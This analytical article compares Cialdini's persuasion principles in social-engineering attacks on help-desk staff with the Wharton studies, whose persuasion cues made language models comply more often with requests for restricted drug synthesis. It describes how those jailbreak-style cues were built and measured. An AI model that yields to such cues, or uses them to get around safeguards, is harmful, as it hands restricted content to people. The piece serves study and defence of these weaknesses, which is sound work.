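# Cialdini's principles of influence on service staff and on language models

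## What the principles are and whom they are used on

Cialdini's principles of influence are seven kinds of cue that make a person more likely to agree to a request. Robert Cialdini, an American psychologist, set out six of them in his 1984 book *Influence*: authority, scarcity, reciprocity, liking, commitment and social proof. He added the seventh, unity, in 2016. He found many of the methods in the field, spending a few years undercover in car dealerships and other sales jobs, according to Macmillan's *Compliance*, a textbook chapter.

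Criminals use the same cues as salespeople when they phone help desks and call centers to get staff to break security rules. Since 2025, researchers at the Wharton School, working with Cialdini, have also tried the cues on language models, the programs behind chatbots. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, reported that the cues made a model far more likely to comply with requests that its developer had designed it to refuse.

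### The seven shortcuts

Cialdini gives one explanation for all seven principles. In *The Science of Persuasion*, a page from Influence at Work, the company he founded, he calls them shortcuts that people use because they have more to decide than they can think through. People keep trusting experts and repaying favors because doing so usually turns out well. But they react to signs that someone is an expert or has done them a favor, and anyone can fake those signs.

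The authority principle is that people follow those they believe to be experts or officials. Passers-by are more likely to give a stranger change for a parking meter if the stranger is in uniform rather than casual clothes, though the uniform has nothing to do with parking.

Reciprocity is the urge to give something in return. If a friend buys lunch on Friday, most people feel they should pay next time. It works between strangers too. In a 2020 post on its security blog, Microsoft cites research in which 20 percent of people who got a holiday card from someone they had never met sent one back.

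People also prefer to say yes to those they like. Cialdini says we like people who are similar to us, compliment us or work with us toward a shared goal. A customer who has spent half an hour joking with the salesman finds it harder to leave without buying.

Social proof, which some authors call consensus, is the habit of looking to other people when unsure what to do. Most visitors choosing between two restaurants on an unfamiliar street pick the full one.

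Commitment (called "consistency" on Cialdini's own site) is people's wish to act in line with what they have already said or done. Health centers that asked patients to write down their next appointment, instead of having staff do it, cut missed appointments by 18 percent.

Cialdini added unity, the seventh principle, in 2016. In Neuroscience Marketing's *What is Unity, Cialdini's 7th Principle?*, an interviewer recalls asking him two years earlier whether he would add anything to the list. He declined because the important techniques mostly fit the original six. Unity is a feeling of shared identity, which Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) call "we-ness" in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, the larger follow-up to the 2025 study. It is close to liking, since similarity contributes to both, but unity can influence people without liking, as when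 they lend money to a brother they dislike.

The last principle is scarcity. People want something more when less of it is available. When British Airways announced in 2003 that it would stop flying Concorde between London and New York, sales rose sharply the next day, even though the plane was no faster than before.

### Where urgency fits

Cialdini treats a deadline as a form of scarcity. A media-studies.ca summary of his scarcity chapter describes a "deadline tactic", in which the seller makes the buyer decide before time runs out. By this account, the tactic works because a missed opportunity is a loss of freedom, and people react to the threat of that loss by wanting the thing more.

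The scarcity principle fits a shopper well but a help-desk worker rather badly. A caller who needs a new password before a meeting in ten minutes isn't offering the worker anything, but the deadline leaves less time to check who is calling. *Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009) draws seven principles from confidence tricks recreated by the BBC programme *The Real Hustle*. One of them, as summarized in Help Net Security's *Scam victim psychology*, is that people who must make an important choice under time pressure switch to a different way of deciding, and hustlers steer them toward one that involves less reasoning. For its experiment, *The effects of persuasion principles on perceived honesty during shoulder surfing attacks* (Jones, Tornblad and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-principle list with no scarcity heading. The list puts the urgent need to seize a rare opportunity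 under "distraction", where strong emotion crowds out critical thought.

Two studies of "urgency" may be about different things, and the difference matters more when the target is a language model. A countdown in a prompt doesn't reduce the model's computing time. If a stated deadline still makes the model more likely to comply, the cause can't be lost checking time, at least not in the direct way it is for a person on the phone.

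Attackers usually combine the cues. In one of Microsoft's examples, a fake chief executive sends the finance chief a message telling them to wire money quickly. The message uses both authority and urgency, and the victim is often afraid to say no.

### The person who answers the phone

Service staff here means help-desk workers, who support an organization's own employees, and call-center workers, who support its customers. Both spend the day helping strangers they can't see, and both can do things that would help an intruder, such as resetting a password, opening an account, or registering a new phone for multi-factor authentication (MFA), the second proof of identity that many logins require.

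Prince (2025), in *Payroll pirates target help desks to siphon employee paychecks*, an article for the identity company Okta, describes one such request and what follows it. The caller phones the help desk and asks for a password reset in the name of a real employee. If the worker agrees, the caller tries to enroll his own device for MFA, gets into the payroll software and changes the employee's bank details. Okta advises not letting first-line staff change MFA settings at all and allowing them to issue only temporary codes, after a successful identity check.

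Help-desk workers are also under pressure to resolve as many calls as possible in the shortest time, which pushes many of them to cut corners on security, according to an older survey of 900 IT professionals covered in Fox Business' *Is Your Company's Help Desk Helping Hackers?* A caller who sets a deadline adds to the pressure from the employer.

Believing the caller is also a reasonable habit. Jones and colleagues build on truth-default theory, which holds that people assume honesty until something triggers suspicion. Most people are honest most of the time, so this assumption is usually right. Triggers include an obvious motive to lie, a statement that contradicts a known fact, and a nervous manner with averted eyes and frequent fidgeting. Over the phone, the worker can't see the caller's eyes or fidgeting, and a caller who has done some research will contradict few known facts.

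This caller is using social engineering, which means getting into a system or an account by deceiving a person instead of attacking the technology. NIST, the US standards institute, gives several definitions in its glossary entry *social engineering*, and the older ones cover only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. The broadest definition also includes unauthorized access and fraud. It suits help desks better because a worker who resets a password for an impostor may reveal nothing.

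The pretext is the false identity and story that make the request look routine. A pretext doesn't necessarily use a principle of influence. For example, "I'm an employee and I'm locked out" contains hardly any cue of influence. If the employee claims to be a finance director, the pretext conveys authority, and if she also claims to have a board meeting in ten minutes, it conveys urgency as well.

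### Calls to the help desk and calls from a fake one

News reports often treat two different attacks as one. In the first, a criminal poses as an employee and deceives the help desk. In the second, a criminal poses as the help desk and deceives an employee, and the real help-desk staff are not part of the conversation.

The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory written with other US, Canadian, Australian and British agencies and updated in July 2025, describes a criminal group that targets large companies and the contractors who run their help desks. Members of the group have posed as IT staff to get employees to hand over one-time login codes, and as employees to get help desks to reset passwords and move a victim's MFA to a device the group controls. The second kind of attack often takes several calls. The callers first find out what steps a reset requires, then phone employees and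 help desks to collect the details they need, and only then ask for the reset. A single operation can therefore involve deceiving both employees and help desks.

Criminals may call employees while posing as the IT help desk, or call the help desk while posing as employees, and confusing the two leads to the wrong remedy. Teaching employees to hang up on fake IT calls does not protect the help desk worker who takes a call from a fake employee. After attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods in spring 2025, the BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks* opened with a warning about criminals who impersonate help desks, though it went on to explain that the trick "also works the other way". The official advice dealt mostly with fake employees. *Incidents impacting retailers*, written by Ellison and Whitehouse for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre,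 urged organizations to review how their help desks authenticate staff before resetting passwords, above all for accounts with special privileges.

Attackers also commonly pose as the help desk. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers bury inboxes in spam then show up on Microsoft Teams*, reports that the security company Arctic Wolf documented more than 400 incidents in which attackers abused the external chat feature in Teams, Microsoft's workplace messaging program. In many of them, the attackers flooded the victim's inbox with junk mail, then wrote minutes later as IT support and offered to fix it. This looks much like reciprocity, except that the attackers created the problem they offered to solve. Google Cloud describes hired callers who ring employees on their personal phones, pose as IT staff and cite a mandatory change to the login system. Posing as IT gives attackers authority because employees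 expect IT to tell them what to do. A caller who poses as a locked-out employee starts as the one who needs help, and has to claim a rank to gain authority or do without it.

### How a language model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They take an enormous amount of human writing and adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next in a passage. At this stage the model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer a question; it may continue a question with more questions. The developers then train it to follow instructions. They give it examples of instructions with good responses, have people or other models rate its answers, and adjust the numbers to make the better-rated kinds of answer more likely.

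A model learns to refuse requests through the same process. Developers collect requests that they don't want the model to fulfil and reward answers that decline them. They also reward it for granting harmless requests that resemble the bad ones, because a model that refuses too much is of little use. Help-desk workers are similarly expected to help whoever turns up but turn some people away. Training gives the model a tendency to refuse rather than a rule to look up. The tendency is stronger for some requests than for others, and the same words can get a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next. Some developers also add filters around the model as a separate safeguard.

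### Counting the difference a cue makes

Since neither people nor models respond the same way every time, researchers count. The compliance rate is the share of trials in which the person or model does what the request calls for. By itself it reveals little about influence, because some would have complied anyway. For that researchers need a matched control, a version of the request as close as possible to the test version but without the cue, or with something neutral in its place. The lift is the compliance rate with the cue minus the rate in the matched control, in percentage points. In the 2026 Wharton experiments the rates were 51.3 percent and 35.3 percent, a lift of 16 points. (In relative terms compliance rose by nearly half, so it is worth checking which figure a headline uses.)

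A good control is hard to write. Jones and colleagues wrote six versions of a scene in which an attacker asks to use somebody's computer. Five versions each used one principle, and the sixth was a control with as few cues as possible. They had readers rate which principles were at work in each version and kept rewriting until only the intended one stood out. The one mismatch they could not remove was that readers saw less commitment and reciprocity in the authority version than in the control.

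Real calls have no control condition, and the rate at which staff comply without any persuasion could be almost anything. Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, has sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over a 2023 cyberattack. The complaint, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply By Asking* (2025), alleges that Cognizant handed over credentials when the caller asked for them, without any elaborate ploy. Cognizant answers that Clorox hired it for a narrow scope of help-desk services, which it reasonably performed (Carrier Management, 2025). *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a California judge dismissed one claim in March 2026 and let most of the case go ahead.

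*Domijn* (2026), a study of companies that register internet domain names, found the opposite. The researchers phoned customer service with an ordinary pretext, a password-reset email that had never arrived, and tried to get the password over the phone or have the email sent to their own address. Every attempt failed. One company asked for a copy of an identity card, and another told the caller to ring back from the phone number in its records. If Clorox's account is right, adding authority or urgency would not have helped the caller there, because simply asking was enough. At the domain companies, where simply asking failed, such a cue could have helped, but nobody knows whether it would have.

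Staff and models also differ in which requests they should refuse. A password reset is a legitimate request that staff should refuse when it comes from the wrong person, whereas the Wharton requests were objectionable in their content. This difference shrinks when a model does the worker's job. In one test scenario in *Aegis* (2026), an AI voice agent handles IT support and is instructed to collect an email address and the answer to a security question before it resets a password.

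Meincke and colleagues call the models' response to social cues "parahuman", meaning that it resembles human behavior, without claiming that the model has human feelings. If the same cues move both staff and models, they may work for the same reasons in both, in which case a defense that protects one will protect the other. Or the similarity may be only in the outcome. Some defenses work in either case. For example, calling back the number on file protects an account however persuasive the caller was. But teaching people to notice when someone is flattering or rushing them depends on why the cues work, because it assumes that a target who notices the cue will resist it.

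## How often the principles appear in attacks on staff, and how much they add

Authority is the most common principle in the attacks that researchers have collected. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2018), in *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks*, took 74 scenarios from four books by social engineers. They split each scenario into steps, each a single exchange between attacker and target, and noted which of Cialdini's original six principles the attacker used. Attackers used authority far more often than any other principle, and when they used a principle in a step, they mostly used only one.

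Jones, Armstrong and colleagues did a similar analysis of phone calls in *How social engineers use persuasion principles during vishing attacks* (2021). Vishing, short for voice phishing, is trying to get information out of somebody by phone. They searched YouTube, Google and two academic search engines and found 86 real calls in 68 articles and videos. Two coders answered 34 yes-or-no questions about each call, grouped under the five-principle list that Jones later used in the shoulder-surfing experiment. Authority appeared in 95.3 percent of the calls, social proof in 90.7 percent, distraction (which includes time pressure) in 89.5 percent and liking in 75.6 percent. Commitment and reciprocity, which share a heading on this list, appeared in 25.6 percent. Nearly half the calls used all of the first four principles but not commitment or reciprocity.

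These percentages are high partly because the coding was generous. Each heading had between five and nine questions, and a single yes was enough to count the principle as present. One question under social proof is whether the victim could reasonably expect some benefit from complying, including having helped the caller. A caller who promises a refund therefore counts as using social proof even if he never mentions what anyone else has done, so the 90.7 percent is not the share of callers who claimed that other people had already agreed. Under authority, any caller who claims to be from a bank or another reputable institution gets a yes, which makes the 95.3 percent close to a count of impersonators. A call also gets a yes if the victim questions the caller's authority.

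In the 86 calls that Jones and colleagues studied, callers seldom claimed authority over the person they rang. Instead, they claimed to belong to a known institution and to have a right to the information. They also seldom said they were in a hurry, and instead said that the information was time-sensitive. Jones and colleagues suggest that a victim can easily check a claim about rank inside their own company, and that favors or flirting from a stranger on the phone would arouse suspicion. Most of this evidence is about people at home, because 65 of the calls went to private individuals and only 21 to organizations.

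### Why the counts can't show what works

Suppose a criminal makes 1,000 calls, claims authority in 950 of them, and succeeds one time in ten whether he claims it or not. A researcher who collects only the 100 successful calls will find a claim of authority in 95 of them, though it added nothing. The researcher would also need the failed calls to compare the success rates with and without the claim.

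Bullée and colleagues studied only successful attacks that social engineers chose to put in their books. Jones and colleagues also searched for failed calls, but they didn't compare them with successful ones, and they acknowledge that they measured how common the principles are, not how effective. They presume that callers use these techniques because they work, but allow that some elements may contribute nothing. A criminal may also claim authority just because the pretext requires it. For example, someone asking about a bank account almost has to claim to be from the bank.

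It is easy to confuse how often attackers use a principle with how much it adds. *Internet-based Social Engineering Attacks, Defenses and Psychology* (2022), a survey of the field, reports from Bullée's work that authority has a greater "effect" than the other five principles together. This "effect" is a frequency, because Bullée and colleagues had counted how often attackers used each principle.

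The opposite mistake is also possible, since a cue that attackers rarely use might work very well. For example, earlier researchers had found little social proof in phishing emails, but when a large company tried it on its own employees, it worked better than both authority and scarcity.

### Fake emails with different cues

The company was a financial institution operating in more than 30 countries. In October 2017 it sent a fake email to more than 56,000 employees, each of whom got one of five versions at random. Every version offered a 95 percent discount on restaurant meals to people who registered through a link. The social proof version said that over 100 colleagues had already used the discount. The scarcity version limited the offer to the first 200 people and said it might close that day. In the authority version, a "Chief Officer" called the offer a priority for the organization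 and expected staff to take part. The other two versions paired social proof with one of the other cues.

| Cue in the email | Employees who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Social proof | 14.6% |
| Social proof and authority | 14.3% |
| Social proof and scarcity | 12.7% |
| Authority | 12.0% |
| Scarcity | 7.8% |

Social proof was the most effective principle, and adding a second cue to it did not help. The researchers argue that employees have seen so many fake messages from bosses and so many expiring offers that they recognize them, while a mention of colleagues is less familiar. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Williams and colleagues analyzed nine simulations sent to about 62,000 public employees and found that urgency and authority did make fake emails more effective.

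The authority version was also rather weak. To protect real managers' reputations, the researchers ruled out using their names, so no employee had heard of the Chief Officer. A criminal would be free to name a real manager. It is also odd for a chief officer to insist on cheap dinners, whereas colleagues might well recommend them. The ranking could easily change with a different request, such as one about an overdue payment.

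A bigger problem is that every email included a cue, so we can't tell how much any of the cues added. If a plain offer would have drawn 14 percent, social proof added almost nothing and scarcity put people off, but if it would have drawn 5 percent, all three cues worked. At most, the design could rank these three particular emails, and the counts don't support even that.

The recipients included call-center workers, but the researchers compared employees by age, length of service and managerial status, not by type of job. People in their first year at the company clicked more often than other staff on every version.

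Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, tested fewer people but used a much wider variety of emails. During 2024 they sent over 13,000 fake emails, based on 31 templates, to about 1,300 employees at 20 companies in one European group. They labeled each template by the emotions it played on (fear, curiosity, greed or altruism) and by whether it used urgency or authority, addressed the reader personally, or seemed to come from inside the company. About 5 percent of the emails led to an unsafe action, such as clicking a link or entering a password.

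Altruism had the strongest association with unsafe actions, followed by an apparent origin inside the company and then by personal details. Authority and urgency had no detectable association. Tóth and colleagues suspect that employees have grown used to both. The financial institution's researchers thought roughly the same about authority and scarcity.

All of these associations are weak. Tóth and colleagues measured them with a rank correlation, a number between −1 and 1 where 0 means no relationship, and the correlation for altruism was 0.070. Squaring that shows that the altruism label accounts for roughly half a percent of the variation in unsafe behavior. Emails that combined several of the stronger cues had a larger effect, but even the most effective combination raised the chance of an unsafe action by only about 15 percent in relative terms.

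The labels are also doubtful. The four most successful templates were all labelled altruism, but to me they look more like ordinary work: a notice that somebody had mentioned the reader in a task-tracking program, a document to sign, a request to update personal details with HR, and a quick approval. Updating your own HR record, for example, doesn't seem altruistic. The template that most plainly asked for help, which also used personal details and seemed to come from inside the company, succeeded only 0.8 percent of the time. The templates also differed in subject, supposed sender and layout, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the wish to help.

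Stajano and Wilson include wanting to help on their list of scam principles, under the name "kindness", but it is not one of Cialdini's seven principles. It matters here because service staff are paid to help and hear routine requests from customers and colleagues all day.

### Fifty calls to phone carriers

Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, tested how call-center workers handle SIM swap requests. A SIM swap moves a phone number to a new SIM card, the chip that ties a phone to its number. Whoever has the new card gets the victim's calls and text messages, including login codes. Criminals get a number swapped by phoning the carrier and posing as the customer.

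The researchers, from Princeton University, opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten at each of five American carriers, and used them for at least a week to build up a call history. Between May and July 2019 their assistants rang customer service and asked to move each number to a new SIM card, always on the pretext that the old one was faulty. They played an attacker who knew only the victim's name and phone number. When they couldn't answer a security question, they said they had forgotten or gave a wrong answer, and continued the call. Apart from this persistence they used no social engineering tactics, so they claimed no rank and set no deadline.

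They got the number in 39 of the 50 calls. At AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon they succeeded every time, 30 out of 30.

Workers at those three carriers first asked for a PIN, where the carrier supported one, and the callers failed. The workers then asked about recent calls or the last payment, which an outsider can arrange to know in advance, and accepted one right answer despite all the wrong ones. On these 30 calls the staff seem to have done what their employers wanted. The weakness was in the procedure, so even a worker who never gave in to flattery or pressure would have made the same swap.

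At the smaller carriers, Tracfone and US Mobile, the callers couldn't answer any of the questions. Six of the ten Tracfone workers and three of the ten at US Mobile made the SIM swap anyway. Some forgot to authenticate the caller, and the software let them proceed.

Several workers also helped callers pass the checks. One at AT&T revealed the month of the last payment, let the caller guess the day several times, and indicated whether the guesses were getting closer. Others gave out part of a billing or email address as a hint. The workers were presumably trying to help a customer with a bad memory.

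These results limit how much any principle of influence could have added. At the three large carriers the compliance rate was already 100 percent, so authority or urgency could not have raised it. At the two small ones it was 45 percent, so a cue could have raised it by at most 55 points. Lee and colleagues made no calls with a cue added, so they can't say how large the increase would have been.

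The researchers consider their success rate a minimum, because a real criminal could also fake the victim's caller ID or ask for a manager. The figure is also old and covers only one kind of account. T-Mobile told them in January 2020 that it had stopped using call logs to identify customers. A follow-up with one contract account at each of the three large carriers suggested that checks on those accounts were stricter, but three calls are too few to establish that. The researchers neither recorded nor transcribed the calls, so nobody can check whether some assistants were more charming than others.

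### The calls in the Clorox case

Clorox's complaint against Cognizant describes something similar at a corporate help desk. Clorox is seeking $380 million and punitive damages, according to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025). The details below are Clorox's allegations, which no court has yet ruled on.

Cognizant ran Clorox's help desk from 2013 to 2023 and had to verify callers through Clorox's identity system and notify the relevant people after each reset, according to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (2025). Clorox alleges that in August 2023 the agents skipped the verification. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes partial transcripts of three calls included in the lawsuit. The intruder asks for password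 resets, and the agents comply without asking for identifying details such as an employee number or a manager's name. In one call he says only that he has no password and can't connect, and the agent offers to give him one. The attacker got more credentials through similar calls the same day, according to the complaint as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Clorox Sues IT Service Provider Cognizant for Causing 2023 Cyber-Attack*.

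If the transcripts are representative, this caller used little besides a pretext. But they are partial, and Clorox selected them. Clorox also has a reason to make the attack look easy, since a skilful deception would make the agents' mistake more forgivable. The caller could have claimed rank or set a deadline in a part of the calls that Clorox left out. Cognizant has blamed Clorox's "inept internal cyber security system", in a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, but that criticism is about who should have stopped the attack and doesn't settle what the caller said.

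### Persuaded, or simply asked?

Both sets of workers were persuaded in the everyday sense, since they believed a false story and acted on it, but there is little sign of persuasion in the narrower sense that matters for Cialdini's principles. The callers to the phone carriers told a dull story about a faulty card and asked for the standard remedy.

This makes recordings of successful attacks even harder to interpret. If one of the Tracfone callers had claimed to be a police officer and had got the swap, anyone studying the recording would naturally credit authority, yet six callers out of ten got the same result without it. Unless researchers know how often staff agree to the plain request, they can't tell whether a cue persuaded the staff member or made no difference.

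The cues may still be useful against staff. Eleven of the 20 calls to the smaller carriers failed, and a convincing display of authority might have made a difference in those calls and in the failed calls to the domain companies. But where staff don't check callers, attackers don't need to apply pressure, so training workers to notice it won't help.

### The missing experiments

There is very little controlled evidence on help-desk and call-center workers. Most experiments send emails to office staff or students, who can ignore a message, reread it or ask a colleague, while someone on the phone has a caller waiting for an answer.

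Omer and Pöhn (2026), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, compared email with other channels. They presented 12 volunteers in Munich with 25 fake messages and asked whether they would respond. Each of five appeals, including authority, fear and greed, came as an ordinary email, a personalized email, a text message, a pop-up window and a phone call. Volunteers said they would respond to 53.3 percent of the personalized emails and 6.6 percent of the phone calls (four out of 60). Some explained that they don't trust phone calls or that the request should have come by email.

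This result can't be taken at face value, because criminals do succeed by phone. The "calls" were recordings of a synthetic voice, so nobody could press the volunteers or answer their doubts. The volunteers also answered as themselves, under an invented name, rather than as service staff. Help-desk workers take requests by phone as part of their job, so they can't object that a request should have come by some other route.

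Omer and Pöhn cite a literature review by Burda and colleagues, which concluded that experiments under-represent attacks through media other than email and websites. *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* (2022) reports that most studies of face-to-face attacks rely on anecdotes. A few experiments have tested attacks by phone. In one at the University of Twente, 40 percent of unwarned staff installed software after a call, compared with 17 percent of warned staff (University of Twente, *UT researcher attacks colleagues*, 2017). That experiment varied the warning but not the persuasion.

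A test of the principles on service staff would not be hard to design. Lee and colleagues already had a fixed pretext, real call centers and a clear measure of success, and could have added a deadline or a claim of rank to half of the calls. They would also have needed carriers that sometimes refuse, because AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon refused none of the calls, so a cue could not have raised the success rate there.

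## How the principles were tested on language models

Nobody has run the controlled phone experiment on service staff, but the equivalent is easy to run on a language model. A model can answer the same request thousands of times with no memory of earlier conversations, so researchers can change a single clause and compare the responses. Meincke and colleagues did this in two studies, reported in papers from 2025 and 2026.

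### The 2025 study

The preliminary study used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and two requests it is supposed to refuse. The user asked the model either to insult them or to explain how to make a restricted drug. For each of the seven principles, the team wrote a prompt that used the principle and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They ran 1,000 conversations for each of the 28 combinations of request, principle and prompt version, 28,000 in total.

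The researchers left the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, at its default, so replies varied between runs. The reciprocity and scarcity prompts needed two exchanges. For those, the researchers generated the model's first reply once and reused it in every conversation, so that only the reply to the final request could vary.

GPT-4o mini also scored the replies. A reply got one point if it did what the user had asked and zero if it didn't. The team checked a smaller sample by hand.

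Compliance rose from 33.3 percent in the controls to 72.0 percent with a persuasion cue. The increase was significant in 13 of the 14 combinations of principle and request. The exception was liking with the drug request, where the model already complied 99.9 percent of the time in the control. The team then tried five more requests (three for insults and two about drugs) in another 70,000 conversations, and the average increase fell from 39 percentage points to 28. They fairly described their findings as an "existence proof" that classic persuasion techniques can influence a model.

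### The 2026 study

In the main study, published in the journal PNAS in May 2026, Meincke and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three ran with reasoning switched on, so they worked through intermediate steps before answering.

The team dropped the insults and chose the drug requests more systematically. They started from the US government's schedules of controlled drugs and its list of regulated ingredients, and grouped the substances into pharmacological categories such as opiates and stimulants. They then piloted every candidate, removed those that the models always refused or always explained, and drew one substance for each of six categories from the rest. They ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations of three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions, or 126,000 in total.

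Newer models often give partial answers, so the team replaced the yes-or-no score with three levels. A reply counted as partial compliance if it named ingredients but left out details such as quantities or temperatures, and as full compliance if it included them. These scores measure how much detail a reply contains, not whether the chemistry would work.

A language model again did the scoring, and two people independently rated 70 randomly chosen conversations to check it, according to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026). The rank correlation between the human and model scores was about 0.73, which the team describes as strong agreement. But 70 conversations can't cover most of the 252 cells. A rank correlation also shows only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a model that consistently scored too generously could still correlate strongly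 with the human raters. Scoring errors probably don't explain the lift, though, because random mistakes tend to shrink the difference between two groups. They would be a problem if a cue changed the style of the replies in a way that the scoring model mistook for compliance.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026), the closest independent follow-up, used a stricter method. Two judge models, neither from the tested model's developer, scored every reply, and a reply counted as compliance only if both scored it that way.

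In the 2026 Wharton study, the pooled compliance rate was 35.3 percent without a cue and 51.3 percent with one. Dolan reports that these rates count compliance "in some capacity", so they include partial answers and don't show how often a cue turned a refusal into full instructions. Cues raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. Each combination compares 3,000 conversations with 3,000 others, so even an increase of about two and a half percentage points would be significant if the conversations are treated as independent.

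Meincke and colleagues suggest the lift was so much smaller than the 39 points of 2025 because the earlier model was smaller and didn't reason, and because an insult is an easier request. The second explanation doesn't fit their numbers very well. In 2025 the model complied with the drug request more often than with the insult, and the lift was nearly the same for both (38 and 39 points). The team also changed the wording, scoring and substances between the two studies, so it's hard to say how much of the drop comes from better models.

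### A matched pair: social proof

Social proof raised compliance from 57 percent to 76 percent in the 2026 study. Each rate comes from 9,000 conversations across the three models and six substances, so the models complied in roughly 1,700 more conversations with social proof than without it.

Both versions of the prompt cast the model as a student and presented the topic as a common one in university courses. The test version differed only in an added clause about what other students commonly do, so any difference in compliance has to come from that clause.

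It is less clear why the clause had an effect. It added that other people do this, which is social proof, but it also made the request sound more like ordinary coursework, which could make a model more likely to answer even if social proof had no effect on it. The control also contained some social proof, because it described the topic as commonly discussed. The 19 points are therefore the effect of strengthening a cue that was already partly there, and the increase over a prompt with no mention of other people could be larger.

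In the 2025 pair, by contrast, the user claimed to have tested other language models and said that 92 percent had complied in the test version, or 8 percent in the control. A model that follows the crowd should refuse when only 8 percent complied, so the lift is the difference between the effects of an encouraging crowd and a discouraging one. It was 5.4 points for the insult and 16.5 for the drug request.

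Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if a survey of people favors it, while a survey of AIs "has no effect". But the crowd in the 2025 prompts was made up of AIs, and compliance rose on both requests. Perhaps the remark applies to the newer models.

### Sixteen points, 45 percent more, or nearly twice the odds

At the pooled rates of the 2026 study, the models would comply in 353 of 1,000 control conversations and in 513 of 1,000 conversations with a cue.

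The lift is 51.3 minus 35.3, or 16 percentage points. In other words, the cue changed the outcome of about one conversation in six.

The ratio is 51.3 divided by 35.3, or 1.45. Compliance became 45 percent more common.

The odds of compliance are the number of times the models comply for each time they refuse. In the controls, the odds are 353 to 647, or 0.55. With a cue, they are 513 to 487, or 1.05. The odds ratio is the second figure divided by the first, or about 1.9.

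Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* gives the same two rates and concludes that a persuasive prompt was enough to "more than double the odds". This is slightly overstated, since the odds ratio is just below 2. More importantly, most readers will take doubled odds to mean that the models became twice as likely to comply, which would have put compliance at about 71 percent. The phrase fits the 2025 study, where the compliance rate itself more than doubled.

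The results for individual principles show how far the three measures can drift apart:

| Result | Control | With cue | Lift (points) | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All principles, 2026 | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16.0 | 1.45 | 1.9 |
| Social proof, 2026 | 57% | 76% | 19 | 1.33 | 2.4 |
| Social proof, insult, 2025 | 90.4% | 95.8% | 5.4 | 1.06 | 2.4 |
| Social proof, drug request, 2025 | 1.0% | 17.5% | 16.5 | 17.5 | 21 |
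| Liking, drug request, 2025 | 99.9% | 99.6% | −0.3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

In 2025, social proof raised compliance with the drug request by 16.5 percentage points, almost exactly the pooled increase in 2026. This took the model from nearly always refusing to answering about one time in six. A developer would worry more about this change than about the same increase on a request the model already granted a third of the time.

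Ratios exaggerate an effect when the control rate is close to zero. "Seventeen times as likely" is correct for that drug request, though the model still refused more than 80 percent of the time. When the control rate is high, ratios make a change look negligible. Social proof raised compliance with the insult by a factor of only 1.06, but it cut refusals by more than half, from 9.6 percent to 4.2 percent.

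Odds ratios avoid some of this, since they show an equally strong effect whether one counts compliance or refusals, but they can be misleading when compliance rates are close to 0% or 100%. With the liking cue, the odds of compliance fell to about a quarter, although refusals rose only from one to four in 1,000. For commitment, the 2025 paper reports an odds ratio above 100,000, because the model complied in every conversation with the cue and, on the drug request, almost never without it. It is sensible to report both compliance rates, since readers can calculate whichever measure they want from them.

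### Why the seven principles can't be ranked

The seven lifts are hard to rank because the controls differed. In the 2026 study, the controls' compliance rates ran from 19 percent for liking to 57 percent for social proof. All seven controls asked the same three models about the same six substances, so the 38-point gap must come from the rest of the text. One control cast the model as a student, another looked like a data request from one program to another, and the published example of the commitment control was just the question.

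The models complied with the bare question 47 percent of the time, more often than with the authority, liking, reciprocity and unity prompts that included the cue (26 to 45 percent). If the published example is typical of all three models, someone using any of those four prompts would have done better to ask the bare question. The cues raised compliance compared with their own controls, but the surrounding story lowered it by more.

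The surrounding text had an even larger effect in 2025. GPT-4o mini answered the bare drug question 0.7 percent of the time, and 99.9 percent of the time in the liking control, which opened with praise of humans in general and politely asked for a favor. It granted the bare request for an insult 18.8 percent of the time, and 90.4 percent of the time in the social proof control, even though that prompt included the claim that nearly all other models had refused. Neither control was meant to persuade, but each changed the rate more than most of the cues did.

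A cue can barely raise compliance from a control rate of 99.9 percent, but it can raise it by almost 100 percentage points from a control rate of 0.7 percent. The lifts for liking and commitment therefore reflect the control rates as well as the strength of the principles. In 2025, Meincke and colleagues explained that they had calibrated the prompts separately for each principle to avoid rates near zero or 100 percent, and in 2026 they again warned against reading the results as a ranking. When they extended the 2025 study to other insults and drugs, commitment was the most reliable principle throughout, but the order of the other six kept changing.

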